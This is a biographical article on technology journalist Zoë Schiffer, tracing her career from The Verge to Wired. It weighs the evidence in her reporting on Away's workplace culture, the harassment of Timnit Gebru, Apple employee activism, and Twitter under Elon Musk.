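# Zoë Schiffer: technology journalist at The Verge, Platformer and Wired

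## Career and the outlets she has worked for

Zoë Schiffer is an American technology journalist who has led business and industry coverage at Wired, a technology magazine and website, since January 2025. Before that she was a reporter at the technology news site The Verge and managing editor of Platformer, an email newsletter about technology companies. Most of her reporting is about what happens inside companies, and much of it draws on employees who talk without their employer's permission. Her best-known work includes a 2019 investigation of the luggage company Away, stories about discontent among Apple employees in 2021, and coverage of Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, which grew into her book *Extremely Hardcore* (2024).

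### Education and first jobs

Schiffer studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, and began her career in the tech industry. *Schiffer departs The Verge for NBC tech investigations team* (Ahmed, 2021), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, lists her as a content manager at a startup and a user experience (UX) writer at the ride-hailing company Uber. A UX writer drafts the words on an app's buttons, menus and error messages. At least one later account places both jobs at Uber. Ahmed's version is probably more reliable because it is earlier and more specific, though it does not name the startup.

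Schiffer then freelanced for publications including the news site Vox and the San Francisco Chronicle. She earned a master's degree in journalism from Stanford University in 2019. While studying there, she reported on technology for KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

### The Verge, with two months at NBC News

The Verge hired her the same year. Its notices give her first title as "reporter", but she also helped Casey Newton, then the site's Silicon Valley editor, put together his daily newsletter about social networks. Three years later, in the Platformer edition *Can platforms outsmart Texas's social media law?*, Newton announced that he was hiring her again and recalled that she used to summarize the day's links before working on her own scoops. She helped with the newsletter for a little over a year, until Newton left The Verge. By late 2021 she was a senior reporter covering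 labor and workplace organizing in the tech industry.

The Verge was then about ten years old, according to a farewell note by Dieter Bohn, one of its founders, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Dieter Bohn Leaves The Verge to Join Google* (2022). It belonged to Vox Media, a digital publisher with several other titles. During Schiffer's years there, the site was free to read and funded mostly by advertising. Its readers ranged from people choosing a phone to people who worked for phone makers. It was also growing, and in January 2022 it described a plan, begun the year before, to add 25 newsroom roles in 18 months.

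In November 2021 Schiffer left for NBC News, part of the large American broadcast network that Comcast owns through its subsidiary NBCUniversal. The network earns much of its income from advertising, and its television audience is far broader than that of any technology site. She joined the small tech investigations team. One of the team's reporters, Cyrus Farivar, was based in San Francisco and had earlier covered privacy and facial recognition, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Cyrus Farivar*. April Glaser, another NBC investigative reporter, had a beat close to Schiffer's, covering the technology industry, labor and workplace culture in Silicon Valley, according to WGBH's *April Glaser*.

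The clearest trace of Schiffer's work at NBC is a story from December 15, 2021. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had just emailed employees to say that their return to the office was postponed from February 1 to a date "yet to be determined". Schiffer posted the news on Twitter, and iMore's *Apple's plan to return to the office has been delayed indefinitely* reprinted her post. The Verge (2021) credited Schiffer and Bloomberg's Mark Gurman with reporting the delay first. It was a smaller story than those she had already published about Apple, but it drew on the same kind of material.

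On January 4, 2022, The Verge announced that Schiffer was returning that week as a senior reporter covering labor and workplace organizing, after what it called a "brief interregnum" at NBC. She had given up the same title and beat two months before, and the notice doesn't explain why she came back so quickly. The editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, praised her reporting on Apple and Netflix for giving a look inside two guarded companies. He was welcoming a new hire, so his praise is better evidence of why The Verge wanted her than of how good the stories were.

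### Platformer

Newton had left The Verge in 2020 to found Platformer, which he described in its first post as "a tiny media company". For two years he was its only full-time journalist. In September 2022 he told readers that he had hired someone, without naming them. The journalism site Nieman Lab's reprint of that post, *What I learned in my second year on Substack* (Newton, 2022), is dated September 22. The edition that named Schiffer followed within days. It includes other people's jokes from September 24 and 25, and in it Newton wrote that she would start "next week". That puts the announcement at about September 26 and her first day in the week of October 3, 2022.

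Platformer was a company of two, so Schiffer's job as managing editor was broader than the title usually implies. A week before the announcement, Newton wrote in Platformer that he had been looking for someone to summarize links, fix his typos, catch broken links and help the business grow, and that it was a bonus that the person he had found was also a reporter. The announcement put more emphasis on reporting. Schiffer would work with him on each day's newsletter, report her own stories and build the audience, while he kept the lead on the main column.

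In September 2023 a part-time colleague, Lindsey Choo, took over much of the link-summarizing, which gave Schiffer and Newton more time to report. Schiffer also built an advertising business. By September 2024, according to Platformer (2024), the single ad in the free weekly edition had brought in nearly six figures in its first year "under Zoë's leadership", and she was answering customer-service emails along with Newton and Choo. Penguin Random House's *Zoë Schiffer*, her publisher's biography from the same years, says only that she was managing editor and covered Twitter, its successor X Corp. and Musk.

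Reporters at larger organizations seldom sell advertising, because a reporter who depends on a company's money has a reason to go easy on it. To avoid this conflict, Platformer's *Ethics policy* bars companies that Platformer covers from advertising there. It also rules out paid consulting and paid speeches at those companies, and Platformer pays its own travel costs when it covers their events.

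Reader subscriptions supplied most of Platformer's revenue. It charged $10 a month and sent nonpaying readers at least one free edition a week. Each free edition went to about 24,000 people when Newton left The Verge, 49,000 a year later, and slightly under 75,000 just before Schiffer arrived. After her first year, the figure was 155,355. Newton reported in Platformer that around 95 percent of the audience paid nothing, which implies about 8,000 paying readers. The list reached 190,196 in September 2024 and about 200,000 a year later.

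It is hard to say how much of the doubling in 2022–23 was due to Schiffer. Newton listed her first among four causes, writing that she "immediately broke a series of stories that attracted thousands of new readers". The others were Musk's takeover of Twitter, Newton's new podcast with The New York Times, and a feature of Substack, then the newsletter's host, that prompted people signing up for one newsletter to take others. Schiffer's reporting and the takeover overlap almost entirely as causes, since the stories she broke were largely about Twitter. The Substack feature alone was bringing in thousands of sign-ups a month, but a year later, after Platformer had moved to another host, Newton called that growth "dubious".

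The link between scoops and income is firmer. Newton called the newsletter "a hits business" in 2022. In 2024 he cited fewer scoops as one reason fewer people were starting paid monthly subscriptions, and in 2025, after Schiffer had left, he wrote in Platformer that "revenue correlates fairly closely with scoops". A site funded by advertising also gains from exclusive news, but the gain reaches its reporters through several layers of management. At Platformer it paid for the second staff position. This is a strong incentive to do original reporting. It is also an incentive to keep covering whichever company readers most want to hear about, which in those two years was Twitter.

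### Wired

On October 31, 2024, Wired's global editorial director, Katie Drummond, told her staff in a memo that Schiffer would join as "Director, Business & Industry". *Wired hires Schiffer as director of business and industry* (Roush, 2024) reprints the memo. Schiffer would be based on the West Coast, report to Brian Barrett and lead the business reporters and editors in the United States and Britain. She officially started in January 2025, but *Uncanny Valley*, a Wired podcast that she co-hosted, launched on the day of the memo. The more senior role made her responsible for other reporters' work, whereas at The Verge she had been responsible for her own stories, and at Platformer for her own stories and part of a small business.

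Wired is by far the largest specialist outlet of her career. It began in 1993, is owned by Condé Nast, which also publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, and earns money from subscriptions and advertising. Its readership grew quickly just after she arrived. An article by Peter Kafka of Business Insider, cited in the online encyclopedia entry *Katie Drummond*, reported 62,000 new subscribers in two weeks and credited coverage of Donald Trump, Musk and DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk led in Trump's government. Some longtime readers disapproved of the magazine's direction, and Roush (2026), in *How Drummond has remade Wired*, quotes a New York Times profile in which Drummond rejects the complaint that it has strayed from its early optimism about technology.

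Public notices suggest that Schiffer still holds the post in late 2026. Talking Biz News published the most recent notice to name her, a staff memo from that spring announcing that a new editor would start on May 11 and report to her. The desk has grown since then. Roush (2026), in *Wired hires Taylor as senior writer*, reported in June that the investigative journalist Kate Taylor was joining it.

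### How a story gets out of a company

The kind of story Schiffer has written since 2019 depends on anonymous sources and leaked documents, both of which companies try to prevent. The reporter knows an anonymous source's identity but does not publish it. Leaked documents are internal messages, memos or files that someone gives to a reporter without the company's permission.

Usually an employee contacts a reporter, or replies to one who has been messaging people on the same team. Reporters try to make this easy. Platformer's editions ended with an address for tips, and by September 2023 they listed Schiffer's address as well as Newton's. The announcement of her hiring asked readers what she and Newton should investigate. Many of those readers worked for the companies Platformer covered. Newton wrote in 2025 that these readers, both executives and ordinary employees, had never felt safe posting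 comments in the newsletter's online chat group, and that people who work on tech policy mostly preferred to talk off the record.

The reporter next has to confirm the person's identity. A work email account, a staff badge or a colleague who can vouch for them is often enough. Documents need a separate check because screenshots are easy to fake. The simplest test is to find a second employee who received the same message and compare the two copies, so an email to a whole workforce is much easier to confirm than a memo to five executives. It is also safer to leak, because the company has thousands of possible leakers to consider. Cook's email of December 2021 went to the whole workforce, and two reporters at competing outlets had the news on the same day.

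Reporters ask the company for comment before publishing or very soon after, partly to be fair and partly to check the story further. The same email shows how this can help. Schiffer posted that Apple was giving "every corporate employee" $1,000 for home office equipment. An Apple spokesperson, Nick Leahy, then told The Verge that the money would go to every employee, including retail workers. Her post was right about the delay and the amount but left out retail workers. A quick post about an internal message can contain this kind of error even when the message is genuine.

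Finally, the reporter decides what to tell readers about the source. Under its ethics policy, Platformer promises anonymity if the source asks for it and Platformer believes the information is in the public interest. According to its *About* page, Platformer names sources whenever possible and describes the role of anyone who needs anonymity "as specifically as circumstances allow". Neither page sets a minimum number of sources, explains how to authenticate a leaked file or requires a call to the company. Those steps are standard practice in journalism, and readers have to trust that the reporter followed them. The ethics policy was last updated in February 2026, more than a year after Schiffer left, so its wording may differ from the rules she worked under.

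The phrase about circumstances covers the hardest judgment in this kind of work, which is how specifically to describe an anonymous source. If a reporter cites "an engineer who attended the meeting," readers can see why they should believe the account, but if only four engineers attended, the company can narrow its search to those four. Citing "a person familiar with the matter" protects the source but gives readers almost no basis for judging the account.

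## Reporting on tech workplaces at The Verge

### The Away investigation

Schiffer's first widely read investigation was into Away. Steph Korey and Jen Rubio founded the company in 2015, and by 2019 investors valued it at $1.4 billion. On December 5, 2019, The Verge published Schiffer's *Emotional baggage*, an account of how Korey, then chief executive, and other managers treated their staff. Four days later, Away announced that Korey was stepping down.

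The tip had come in September, after Schiffer published an unrelated story about workplace bullying. A reader emailed to ask whether she had heard of Away, where the situation was "a lot worse". In an interview for Inside Edition's *Away Scandal* (2019), Schiffer said that former employees from several teams, including customer service, legal and marketing, then described similar problems. Many had kept records. Away's staff used Slack, a workplace chat program whose channels many employees can read at once, and Schiffer received many screenshots. She said these convinced her she had a big story.

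She spoke to 14 former employees, according to Business Insider. They described a company where almost every conversation happened in front of colleagues. Employees were not supposed to email each other, direct messages were for small requests such as asking someone to lunch, and the company discouraged private channels. Managers criticized people's work in the open channels and expected quick replies at night and on weekends. In one message from 2018, Korey told six customer service managers that she would not consider any more requests from them for paid time off or working from home, which she presented as a way to teach them "the career skill of accountability".

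Korey defended the use of Slack as more inclusive, telling The Verge that she and Rubio had seen women and underrepresented groups left out of important emails and meetings. In *Reports of a Toxic Culture at Away and Misunderstanding Inclusivity*, Bellstrom and Hinchliffe (2019) agreed that email can exclude people but thought that Away's open channels had become "a one-way megaphone for the company's executives".

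Away also sent Business Insider a list of five "factual inaccuracies" in what Schiffer had written about Slack. It denied banning email or direct messages. Korey's explanation of why the company preferred Slack to email suggests it had at least a strong policy, though not necessarily a ban.

A more serious dispute was over a private channel called #Hot-Topics, where LGBTQ employees and people of color complained about work and joked about white male colleagues. Away fired six people over it. Schiffer described the channel as a place to vent. Away said it fired the six for violating company policy and local laws, but the former employees told Schiffer that the company's stated reason was racist comments. She conceded to Inside Edition that some of the messages were "in the grey area". Readers can't judge whether the firings were justified without seeing the messages.

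The Verge published several updates, clarifications and corrections on December 5 and 6, according to New York Times reporting quoted by The Fashion Law. It stood by the story.

### Was it abuse or strict management?

Some technology writers thought the story was unfair. On the day it appeared, Frommer (2019) noted in *Away, 'toxic culture' stories, and Slack* that it relied mostly on anecdotes from unnamed former employees. He thought the screenshots could have come from many ambitious chief executives with high standards. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wrote in *The Other Shoe Drops* (2019) that all six people quoted were anonymous former employees and that Korey was the only executive whose Slack messages served as evidence. He disclosed that Away had sponsored 21 episodes of his podcast.

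The objection to anonymous sources is weaker here than it would be for most stories, because the main evidence was in writing. Korey accepted that it was genuine and said she was "appalled" to read her own messages. The screenshots don't show how typical those messages were. Unhappy people chose them, and the company had added more than 100 employees in the previous year. Schiffer said about 30 more people contacted her after publication, and some confirmed the account on Twitter under their own names. This makes it less likely that she had found only a few isolated grievances, but people who agree with a story are also more likely to write to its author.

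Gruber's best example was a set of suitcases that Away had used in a beach photo shoot and then shipped to customers, dented and sandy. He asked why a chief executive shouldn't be furious about that. It's a fair question, and the public reprimand that followed could pass for strict management. The message about time off is harder to defend, because Korey was withdrawing leave from six people and telling them it was for their own development. *After bullying and a weak apology, Away CEO goes away*, a blog post on the affair, called Schiffer's article "well reported" and the management's behavior emotionally abusive.

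### Korey's departure and return

Korey apologized for her messages on December 6, saying, "It was wrong, plain and simple." The same day, The Verge obtained managers' instructions to staff, which it published in *Here's the leaked memo in which Away tells employees not to fave* (2019). Employees were not to share the article, "like" it or respond to comments about it, even from their personal accounts. Gruber thought any company in a public relations crisis would do the same. Companies usually want one spokesperson, but an order about what employees may "like" on their own accounts goes well beyond that.

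On December 9, Away named Stuart Haselden, the chief operating officer of the clothing company Lululemon, as its next chief executive. Korey was to become executive chairman. Away told The Wall Street Journal that it had been looking for a new chief executive since the spring. The Verge's *Away replaces CEO Steph Korey after Verge investigation* (2019) took this to imply that the reporting was not the reason for the change. Gruber suspected that the board had already been planning to remove Korey and had let the story run without defending her.

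Axios' *How an out-of-depth CEO led to struggles at Away* gives the most detailed account of the handover, based on three sources close to the situation. Haselden had already agreed to join as president and chief operating officer, and those involved expected him to succeed Korey in about six months. After Schiffer's article appeared, Korey offered to hand over at once, and the board accepted, though it hadn't demanded this. If this is right, the article brought forward a change that Away had already planned. Korey similarly told the Times later that the company had let inaccurate reporting "influence the timeline" of its plan. The Axios sources were anonymous too, and may have wanted to make the handover look orderly.

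Twelve more workers, including current employees, spoke to The Verge for *New Away leaks reveal employees worked without heat*, published on December 17. Their complaints were mostly about the buildings they worked in. The team that painted customers' initials on suitcases had moved in July to a room in Brooklyn with no heat and lingering paint fumes. Workers reported headaches and nausea, and one of them called the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The Verge reported that OSHA's inspection found airborne substances within acceptable limits, although this weakened the workers' case about the fumes. Store employees described broken air conditioning, mold, mice and, at one shop, a safe too full of cash to close.

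In January 2020 Korey returned as co-chief executive alongside Haselden. She told staff that Away had hired a leading defamation law firm, which had found "deliberate lies and distortions" in the reporting, and that the company had demanded retractions and corrections. Hanbury reprinted her message in *Here's the full Slack message from Away's returning CEO*, and it named no specific falsehood. Gizmodo reported that Away's spokespeople hadn't identified any either, and that the company had not yet taken legal action. Nilay Patel replied for The Verge that Korey's apology and resignation spoke for themselves. His reply was a good answer about the messages but didn't settle the disputes over the email rules or #Hot-Topics.

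Korey's return also contradicted part of Gruber's argument, and he added a note to his post saying her reinstatement seemed to have proved him wrong.

In the summer of 2020, Korey posted on Instagram that some online outlets had almost no editorial standards and that defamation suits should be easier to bring. Employees objected in an anonymous letter. Rubio and Haselden replied that Haselden would become sole chief executive within the year, as The Verge's *Away says co-CEO Steph Korey will step down this year* (2020) reported. The headline linked the departure to her posts, but Rubio and Haselden called the date "the original timeline", so a public dispute may again have revealed an existing plan.

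### Google and the harassment of Timnit Gebru

Google had a longer history of open protest than most technology companies. In 2018 some 20,000 employees walked out over its handling of sexual harassment. The dispute Schiffer covered most closely began on December 2, 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on the ethics of artificial intelligence, lost her job there. Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, said she had resigned.

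Schiffer's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google*, published in March 2021, covers what happened to Gebru afterwards, concentrating on two men with no obvious earlier connection to her work. Pedro Domingos was a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. Michael Lissack had exposed fraud on Wall Street in the 1990s and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his former firm. Both men argued publicly that Gebru's paper was advocacy presented as research. Lissack tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the controversy, and emailed her supporters and former colleagues. He told one of them that she was "next". Anonymous accounts sent Gebru racist abuse.

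Schiffer interviewed Gebru, Domingos and Lissack for the article, and The Verge checked some of the claims made by the two men and their allies. George Washington University could not verify the visiting research professorship on Lissack's résumé, though he forwarded an email from a professor there who called him a guest lecturer. Two of the accounts attacking Gebru purportedly belonged to Google employees, but a Google spokesperson confirmed that neither person worked there. Domingos had promoted one of these accounts as a real insider's.

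Schiffer did not establish who ran the anonymous accounts. Gebru suspected that someone had created them to harass her. The check with Google supports her suspicion about those two accounts but doesn't connect them to Domingos or Lissack. Gebru also blamed Dean, who had stayed silent for months, for enabling the campaign. On March 1, Dean wrote publicly that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want to hear from him.

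Schiffer's sympathies are plain in the article. When Lissack compared his suspension from Twitter to the Salem witch trials, she remarked that he had cast himself as the persecuted woman rather than the "misogynistic male judge". The documented emails and tweets were damaging enough without her comment.

She also wrote that Google had fired Gebru, and reported Dean's denial. She was more exact on a podcast six months later, when Patel said that Gebru had threatened to go on leave. Schiffer corrected him, saying that Gebru had said she would resign if Google didn't fix certain problems, and that Google had accepted her resignation with immediate effect. This explains how the two sides could describe the exchange so differently.

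Other coverage of the dispute in The Verge was secondhand. *Google's ethical AI researchers complained of harassment long before Timnit Gebru's firing*, from April 2021, summarizes an investigation by Bloomberg. Gebru and another researcher had reported a colleague accused of sexual harassment elsewhere, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team with her, had told Dean that women on the research team were being undermined. The Verge also obtained a statement from Google, which said that it investigates all allegations. The article concludes that Bloomberg's findings further validated Gebru's account, which is a little too strong because some of the evidence was her own complaints.

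### Apple employees speak up

Apple was much more secretive, and its corporate employees had rarely protested in public. In May 2021 it hired Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, to work on advertising. His memoir, *Chaos Monkeys*, described most women in the San Francisco Bay Area as "soft and weak". He said the book was satire. Women in an Apple Slack channel for software engineers wrote a letter asking the company to investigate how it came to hire him.

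Schiffer recounted that summer's events in September 2021 on Patel's podcast, Decoder, in the episode *How Slack changed Apple's employee culture, with Zoë Schiffer* (Patel, 2021). She said the employees had meant the letter to stay internal, but a few of them invited colleagues on Twitter to sign it. Reporters noticed and looked for a copy, The Verge published it, and García Martínez was out of Apple within hours. Abril (2021), in *Apple employee activism sparked over ex-Facebook hire (and dismissal)*, saw the petition as a change for a workforce that had been relatively silent.

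It is hard to say whether García Martínez lost his job because of the letter or its publication. More than 2,000 employees had signed before The Verge obtained it, according to *'Misogynistic' Apple hire is out hours after employees call for investigation*, and his Slack account stopped working shortly after the petition began circulating inside the company. Apple told The Verge that behavior that demeans people "has no place here". According to Schiffer, the signatories had not asked for his dismissal but wanted to know whether anyone had read the book before hiring him. *Misogyny And Accountability At Apple*, a post by NoxAeternum (2021) on the forum MetaFilter, records that the investor Paul Graham was among those who defended him.

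The next letter had a less obvious effect. In early June, Tim Cook told employees to return to the office three days a week from September. Employees in a Slack channel called Remote Work Advocacy wrote a letter asking for more flexibility, which The Verge obtained. BBC's *Apple employees rally against office working plan* reported their claim that Apple's policy had "already forced some of our colleagues to quit". Gruber (2021) found the letter self-indulgent and far too long. "Companies are not democracies," he wrote. Because such letters kept leaking to Schiffer, he thought Apple should never have set up a company-wide Slack.

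Apple delayed its return to the office, first to October at the earliest and then to January 2022. Patel suggested on the podcast that the company had given in to both its employees and the Delta variant of the coronavirus. The virus is the better-supported explanation, since Fortune (2021) attributed the first delay to rising infections and many other companies, including The Verge's parent, made the same decision. Schiffer noted that the campaign went quiet almost as soon as the deadline moved. Bove (2022) reported in *Apple employees claim they're doing 'exceptional work' remotely* that a year later Cook was ordering people back and employees were objecting again.

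Schiffer published several more Apple stories that August, including one about employees' privacy. Apple encouraged staff to use their personal Apple accounts for work, then told them not to wipe their computers when they left, so private messages and photos could remain on computers they had to return. Schiffer said on Decoder that many employees had contacted her to disagree, arguing that they had consented to this. Others replied that it is hard to refuse when a manager is setting up your laptop.

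### The pay survey

Apple had said since 2016 that it paid men and women equally for similar work. Some employees doubted this and tried to collect their own figures. Apple shut down two of their surveys, saying that the first contained personally identifiable information and that employees had improperly run the second on a corporate account. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, then started one outside the company's systems.

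About 2,000 of roughly 147,000 employees replied. Scarlett's early analysis found that men earned 6 percent more than women. For Schiffer's *Apple says it has pay equity* (2021), The Verge obtained the data and did its own analysis of about 1,400 technical jobs, sorting them by level and comparing median salaries, which a few extreme answers can't distort much.

| Technical respondents | Difference |
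|---|---|
| Mid-level salary, men compared with women | men 6.25% higher |
| Mid-level salary, white compared with non-white | white employees 5.06% higher |
| Entry- and mid-level stock grants, non-white compared with white | non-white employees roughly 11% lower |
| Principal engineer salary, women compared with men | women 1.2% higher |

The article acknowledged that these numbers had limits, since employees chose whether to take part and those who suspected they were underpaid had more reason to do so. The Verge left out about 520 non-technical respondents because there were too few of them, a decision Scarlett disputed. She also distrusted the result for principal engineers because she thought the best-paid men were less likely to reply.

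A more basic problem is that the analysis didn't account for education or years of experience. Apple claimed that people earn the same for similar work "with comparable experience and performance". A gap between medians at the same job level is compatible with that claim, so the headline's statement that the survey "suggests otherwise" went slightly too far. Scarlett said she wasn't trying to reach definitive conclusions. She wanted an outside audit whose data employees could see.

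Apple answered The Verge's questions by repeating its public statement on pay equity. Deirdre O'Brien, its head of retail and human resources, later told staff in a video that Apple had pay equity and worked with a third party to check it. Schiffer said on Decoder that Apple did "not comment about these stories". That was too sweeping, because Apple had emailed The Verge statements about both García Martínez and pay, though it had not released the pay data.

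### How Slack changed organizing

Schiffer said the unrest at Apple arose because employees could finally find each other. Before 2019, she said, teams communicated separately, often through Apple's own iMessage, and employees tended to see a grievance as a private matter with their manager. Slack let anyone create a channel open to the whole company. When the pandemic sent people home, Slack in effect became the office, and an employee who didn't want to return could discover thousands who felt the same. This made it much easier for workers to organize, that is, to act together through letters, surveys, walkouts or unions to change how a company is run.

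Slack had mostly benefited managers at Away, who used it to watch and reprimand staff, until the same messages became evidence against them. Casey Newton made this point in The Verge's *The Away scandal is a moment of reckoning for Slack* (2019), describing workplace tools as enabling "surveillance that goes both ways". At Apple, employees used Slack to organize, and management tried to restrict it.

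In late August 2021 Apple refused to allow a channel about pay equity. Its rules required channels to serve the company's business or belong to a recognized club or diversity group. Yet a channel about dogs had more than 5,000 members and one for dad jokes had more than 2,000, according to Schiffer's story as excerpted on Slashdot. Apple told employees that the rules applied only to new channels. Labor lawyers told The Verge that the company was getting close to unlawful interference with organizing, though Schiffer wrote that it was unclear whether employees would win in court.

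She doubted that closing Slack would now help Apple, because the organizers had already met and could move elsewhere, as some had. Scarlett and about 15 colleagues had started #AppleToo, which collected accounts of discrimination and harassment and organized partly on Discord, a chat service outside Apple's control. Corporate staff ran the project, but most of the accounts came from store and customer support workers.

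Schiffer also guessed that "the vast majority" of Apple employees were happy with things as they were and disliked the leaks. This is an important qualification to her coverage, which drew on employees unhappy enough to talk. Slack can explain how those employees met, but it probably explains less about why they were angry, since Google's employees had organized a far larger protest three years earlier.

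She told Patel that the movement might grow as Google's had, or that its organizers might become frustrated and leave. Several soon left or were fired. Apple fired Ashley Gjøvik, a program manager who had complained of harassment and of toxic waste beneath her office, for allegedly sharing confidential records. KQED's *Apple Fires #AppleToo Leader as Part of Leak Probe* reported that the company also fired an #AppleToo leader during an investigation of leaks, and that she called the firing retaliation. Scarlett had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to organize. Gurman and Eidelson (2021) reported in *Apple worker who led protest movement is leaving after settlement* that she agreed in November 2021 to leave Apple under a settlement and asked to withdraw the complaint.

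Apple's pay practices were disputed again in 2024, when two women sued the company. They alleged that it had based starting salaries on applicants' previous pay and, after California outlawed that practice, had asked what pay they expected instead, which preserved the pay gap. In 2021, Apple had told The Verge only that it did not ask for salary history. Fortune (2024) reported that one of the women, Justina Jong, said she was earning about $10,000 less than a male colleague.

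## Platformer, Twitter under Musk and the book

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, less than four weeks after Schiffer started at Platformer. Within about a week he laid off half of the company's roughly 7,500 employees. Platformer had two journalists and competed with large newsrooms, but it broke a good deal of the news, partly because Schiffer had found sources inside Twitter before the sale closed.

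### How two reporters covered the takeover

In an interview with the Santa Barbara Independent, Hayden's *Elon Musk's Worst Nightmare Lives in Santa Barbara* (2024), Schiffer described how her reporting on Musk and Twitter began. In the summer of 2022, while Musk and Twitter were in court over whether he had to buy the company, someone frustrated with how things were going at Twitter gave her a batch of documents. One presentation described a plan to sell adult content in competition with the subscription site OnlyFans. Twitter had dropped the plan because it couldn't be sure of keeping out sexual images of children. Schiffer was still at The Verge, but she reported the story with Newton, and Platformer later listed it among the work its subscribers had paid for.

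After that, she said, "the floodgates opened". People became more willing to talk as Musk inspired less loyalty. Her main problem was finding sources who still worked at Twitter, since laid-off employees could describe past meetings but usually couldn't see current Slack messages.

Schiffer told Hayden that she shared the byline on all her Twitter stories with Newton, so readers can't tell who found what. She often posted news on Twitter first, and the day's scoops then went into a longer account in the newsletter. On a Saturday in mid-November the two reported that Twitter was cutting contract workers, about 4,400 of 5,500 by the next day. The company had told neither the contractors nor their managers. "Found out through your tweet and just happened to check," a content moderation worker told them.

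Platformer's *Inside the Twitter meltdown*, from November 10, is an example of a single day's reporting. Musk had emailed the whole staff shortly before midnight, ordering them back to the office that day. A company lawyer replied on Slack that employees had no obligation to go. Platformer quoted the message without naming its author and asked an outside labor lawyer about the argument. The outside lawyer doubted that the contracts were strong enough to support it. The edition also reported that Twitter's head of sales, Robin Wheeler, had resigned, but Platformer corrected this the same evening because the company had persuaded her to stay.

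In his review of the year, Newton singled out three Platformer scoops: the account of the first day of layoffs, and two stories about Musk's anxiety over the popularity of his own posts. Schiffer told Hayden that writing about Musk brought in "literally thousands of new subscribers every single month". She had mixed feelings about this, saying that Musk already got too much attention, "and now I'm a part of that", and that she wanted to change direction.

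In January 2024, Platformer left Substack for another host, Ghost, because Newton thought Substack was unwilling to moderate pro-Nazi content, according to TheWrap's *Tech News Site Platformer Quits Substack Over Pro-Nazi Content*. Leaving meant giving up a source of growth.

### The warning about paid verification

A blue check mark on Twitter used to mean that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. Musk thought this favored media elites and wanted to sell the badge to anyone who subscribed to Twitter Blue. Sales began on November 9, 2022. Impostors immediately bought badges, and one posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took six hours to remove the post. Ortutay (2022) reported in *Twitter blue checkmarks go offline after wave of imposter accounts* that the subscription was unavailable by November 11.

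The following Monday, Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* revealed a seven-page document that Twitter's trust and safety team, which dealt with abuse and fraud, had circulated on November 1. The team gave its highest risk rating, "P0", to the impersonation of world leaders, advertisers and election officials, and to scammers who would pay for a badge if they expected to make more than it cost. It also warned that Twitter had no automated way to remove the badges that about 400,000 accounts had under the old system.

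When the team wrote this, Musk was considering charging $99 a year. He settled on $8 a month, which is almost the same over a year, but it meant a prankster could pay for just one month.

The warnings were in writing, but Platformer relied on anonymous sources for how management received them. The sources said the team had presented the document to Esther Crawford, the product director in charge of Blue, and that Musk and his lawyer Alex Spiro had also been briefed. They said Crawford seemed sympathetic but refused any change that would delay the launch. The team did win a separate "official" badge for some prominent accounts. Crawford did not respond to Platformer, and the article includes no reply from Musk.

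MobileSyrup's *Twitter document warned Musk of Blue problems ahead of launch* (2022) pointed out that plenty of outsiders had predicted the same problems. The document mattered because it showed that the company's own specialists had warned its leaders in time. Yoel Roth, who had led the team until he resigned on November 10, later confirmed this at a conference, saying that paid verification "went off the rails in exactly the ways that we anticipated," according to KRDO. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the document supports him.

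Musk told staff he wouldn't relaunch Twitter Blue until the company had impersonation under control. He brought it back in mid-December, and a Washington Post columnist soon got a fake senator's account verified.

The damage to advertising is harder to trace to Blue alone, because advertisers would probably have been nervous even if the badge had worked. Eli Lilly paused its campaigns straight after the hoax, but General Motors first gave the elections as its reason for pausing, according to Slack messages in the same Platformer edition. GroupM, the world's largest ad buyer, rated Twitter "high risk" because so many senior security and safety staff had left.

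### Did engineers boost Musk's posts?

On February 14, 2023, Schiffer and Newton published their most disputed Twitter story, *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, in Platformer. Two days earlier, Musk and President Joe Biden had both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles during the Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got about 9.1 million. Musk deleted his post and flew back to San Francisco that night to question his engineers.

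At 2:36 on Monday morning, Elon Musk's cousin James Musk asked on Slack for anyone who could write software to help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it. By the afternoon, Platformer reported, Twitter had changed its code so that Elon Musk's posts skipped the filters that choose what users see. The system multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000, ranking them above everyone else's, and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Many users did see an unusual number of his posts that day. Platformer's sources said Twitter then lowered the multiplier but kept it.

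Musk joked about his dominance of the feed on Tuesday. On Friday he called the article "bogus", Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*. Musk said the source was an employee who had been on paid leave for months and had accepted a job at Google, and that Twitter would sue him. Schiffer and Newton called this "completely false" and stood by their reporting. Musk didn't name the employee, so Mollman could not check the accusation.

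Musk also said that a review of his likes and views over six months disproved the story, and that a bug had briefly given replies too much prominence. The review is weak evidence because a boost that ran at full strength for about a day could easily be lost in six months of data. The bug is a better explanation, since it could account for the replies that filled people's feeds. James Musk's message about engineers "debugging" something fits either version. Platformer itself reported internal estimates that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as some engineers thought they should, so there may have been a fault to fix.

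The multiplier is therefore the central issue, and Platformer's evidence for it came from documents it didn't publish and people it didn't name. Even so, its account is more convincing than Musk's because it explains specifically how the system worked and draws on several people, including someone who still worked at Twitter. Musk attributed everything to one absent employee.

Musk directed his legal threat at the alleged source. He had also threatened employees over leaks in December, and Schiffer had responded by posting a link to a handbook for tech workers with the words "you have rights". Schiffer told Hayden that after each story her phone filled with abusive videos and images while Newton's stayed silent. When she asked Musk's associates for comment, some emailed her boss.

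She stopped posting on the site, by then called X, in November 2023. She cited Musk's hostility to the press and his baseless insinuation that Roth was a pedophile, which had forced Roth to leave his home. Leaving meant giving up an audience of more than 100,000 followers on a site she had used to break news. Platformer quit X as well, and Newton later wrote in Platformer that this too was a matter of principle.

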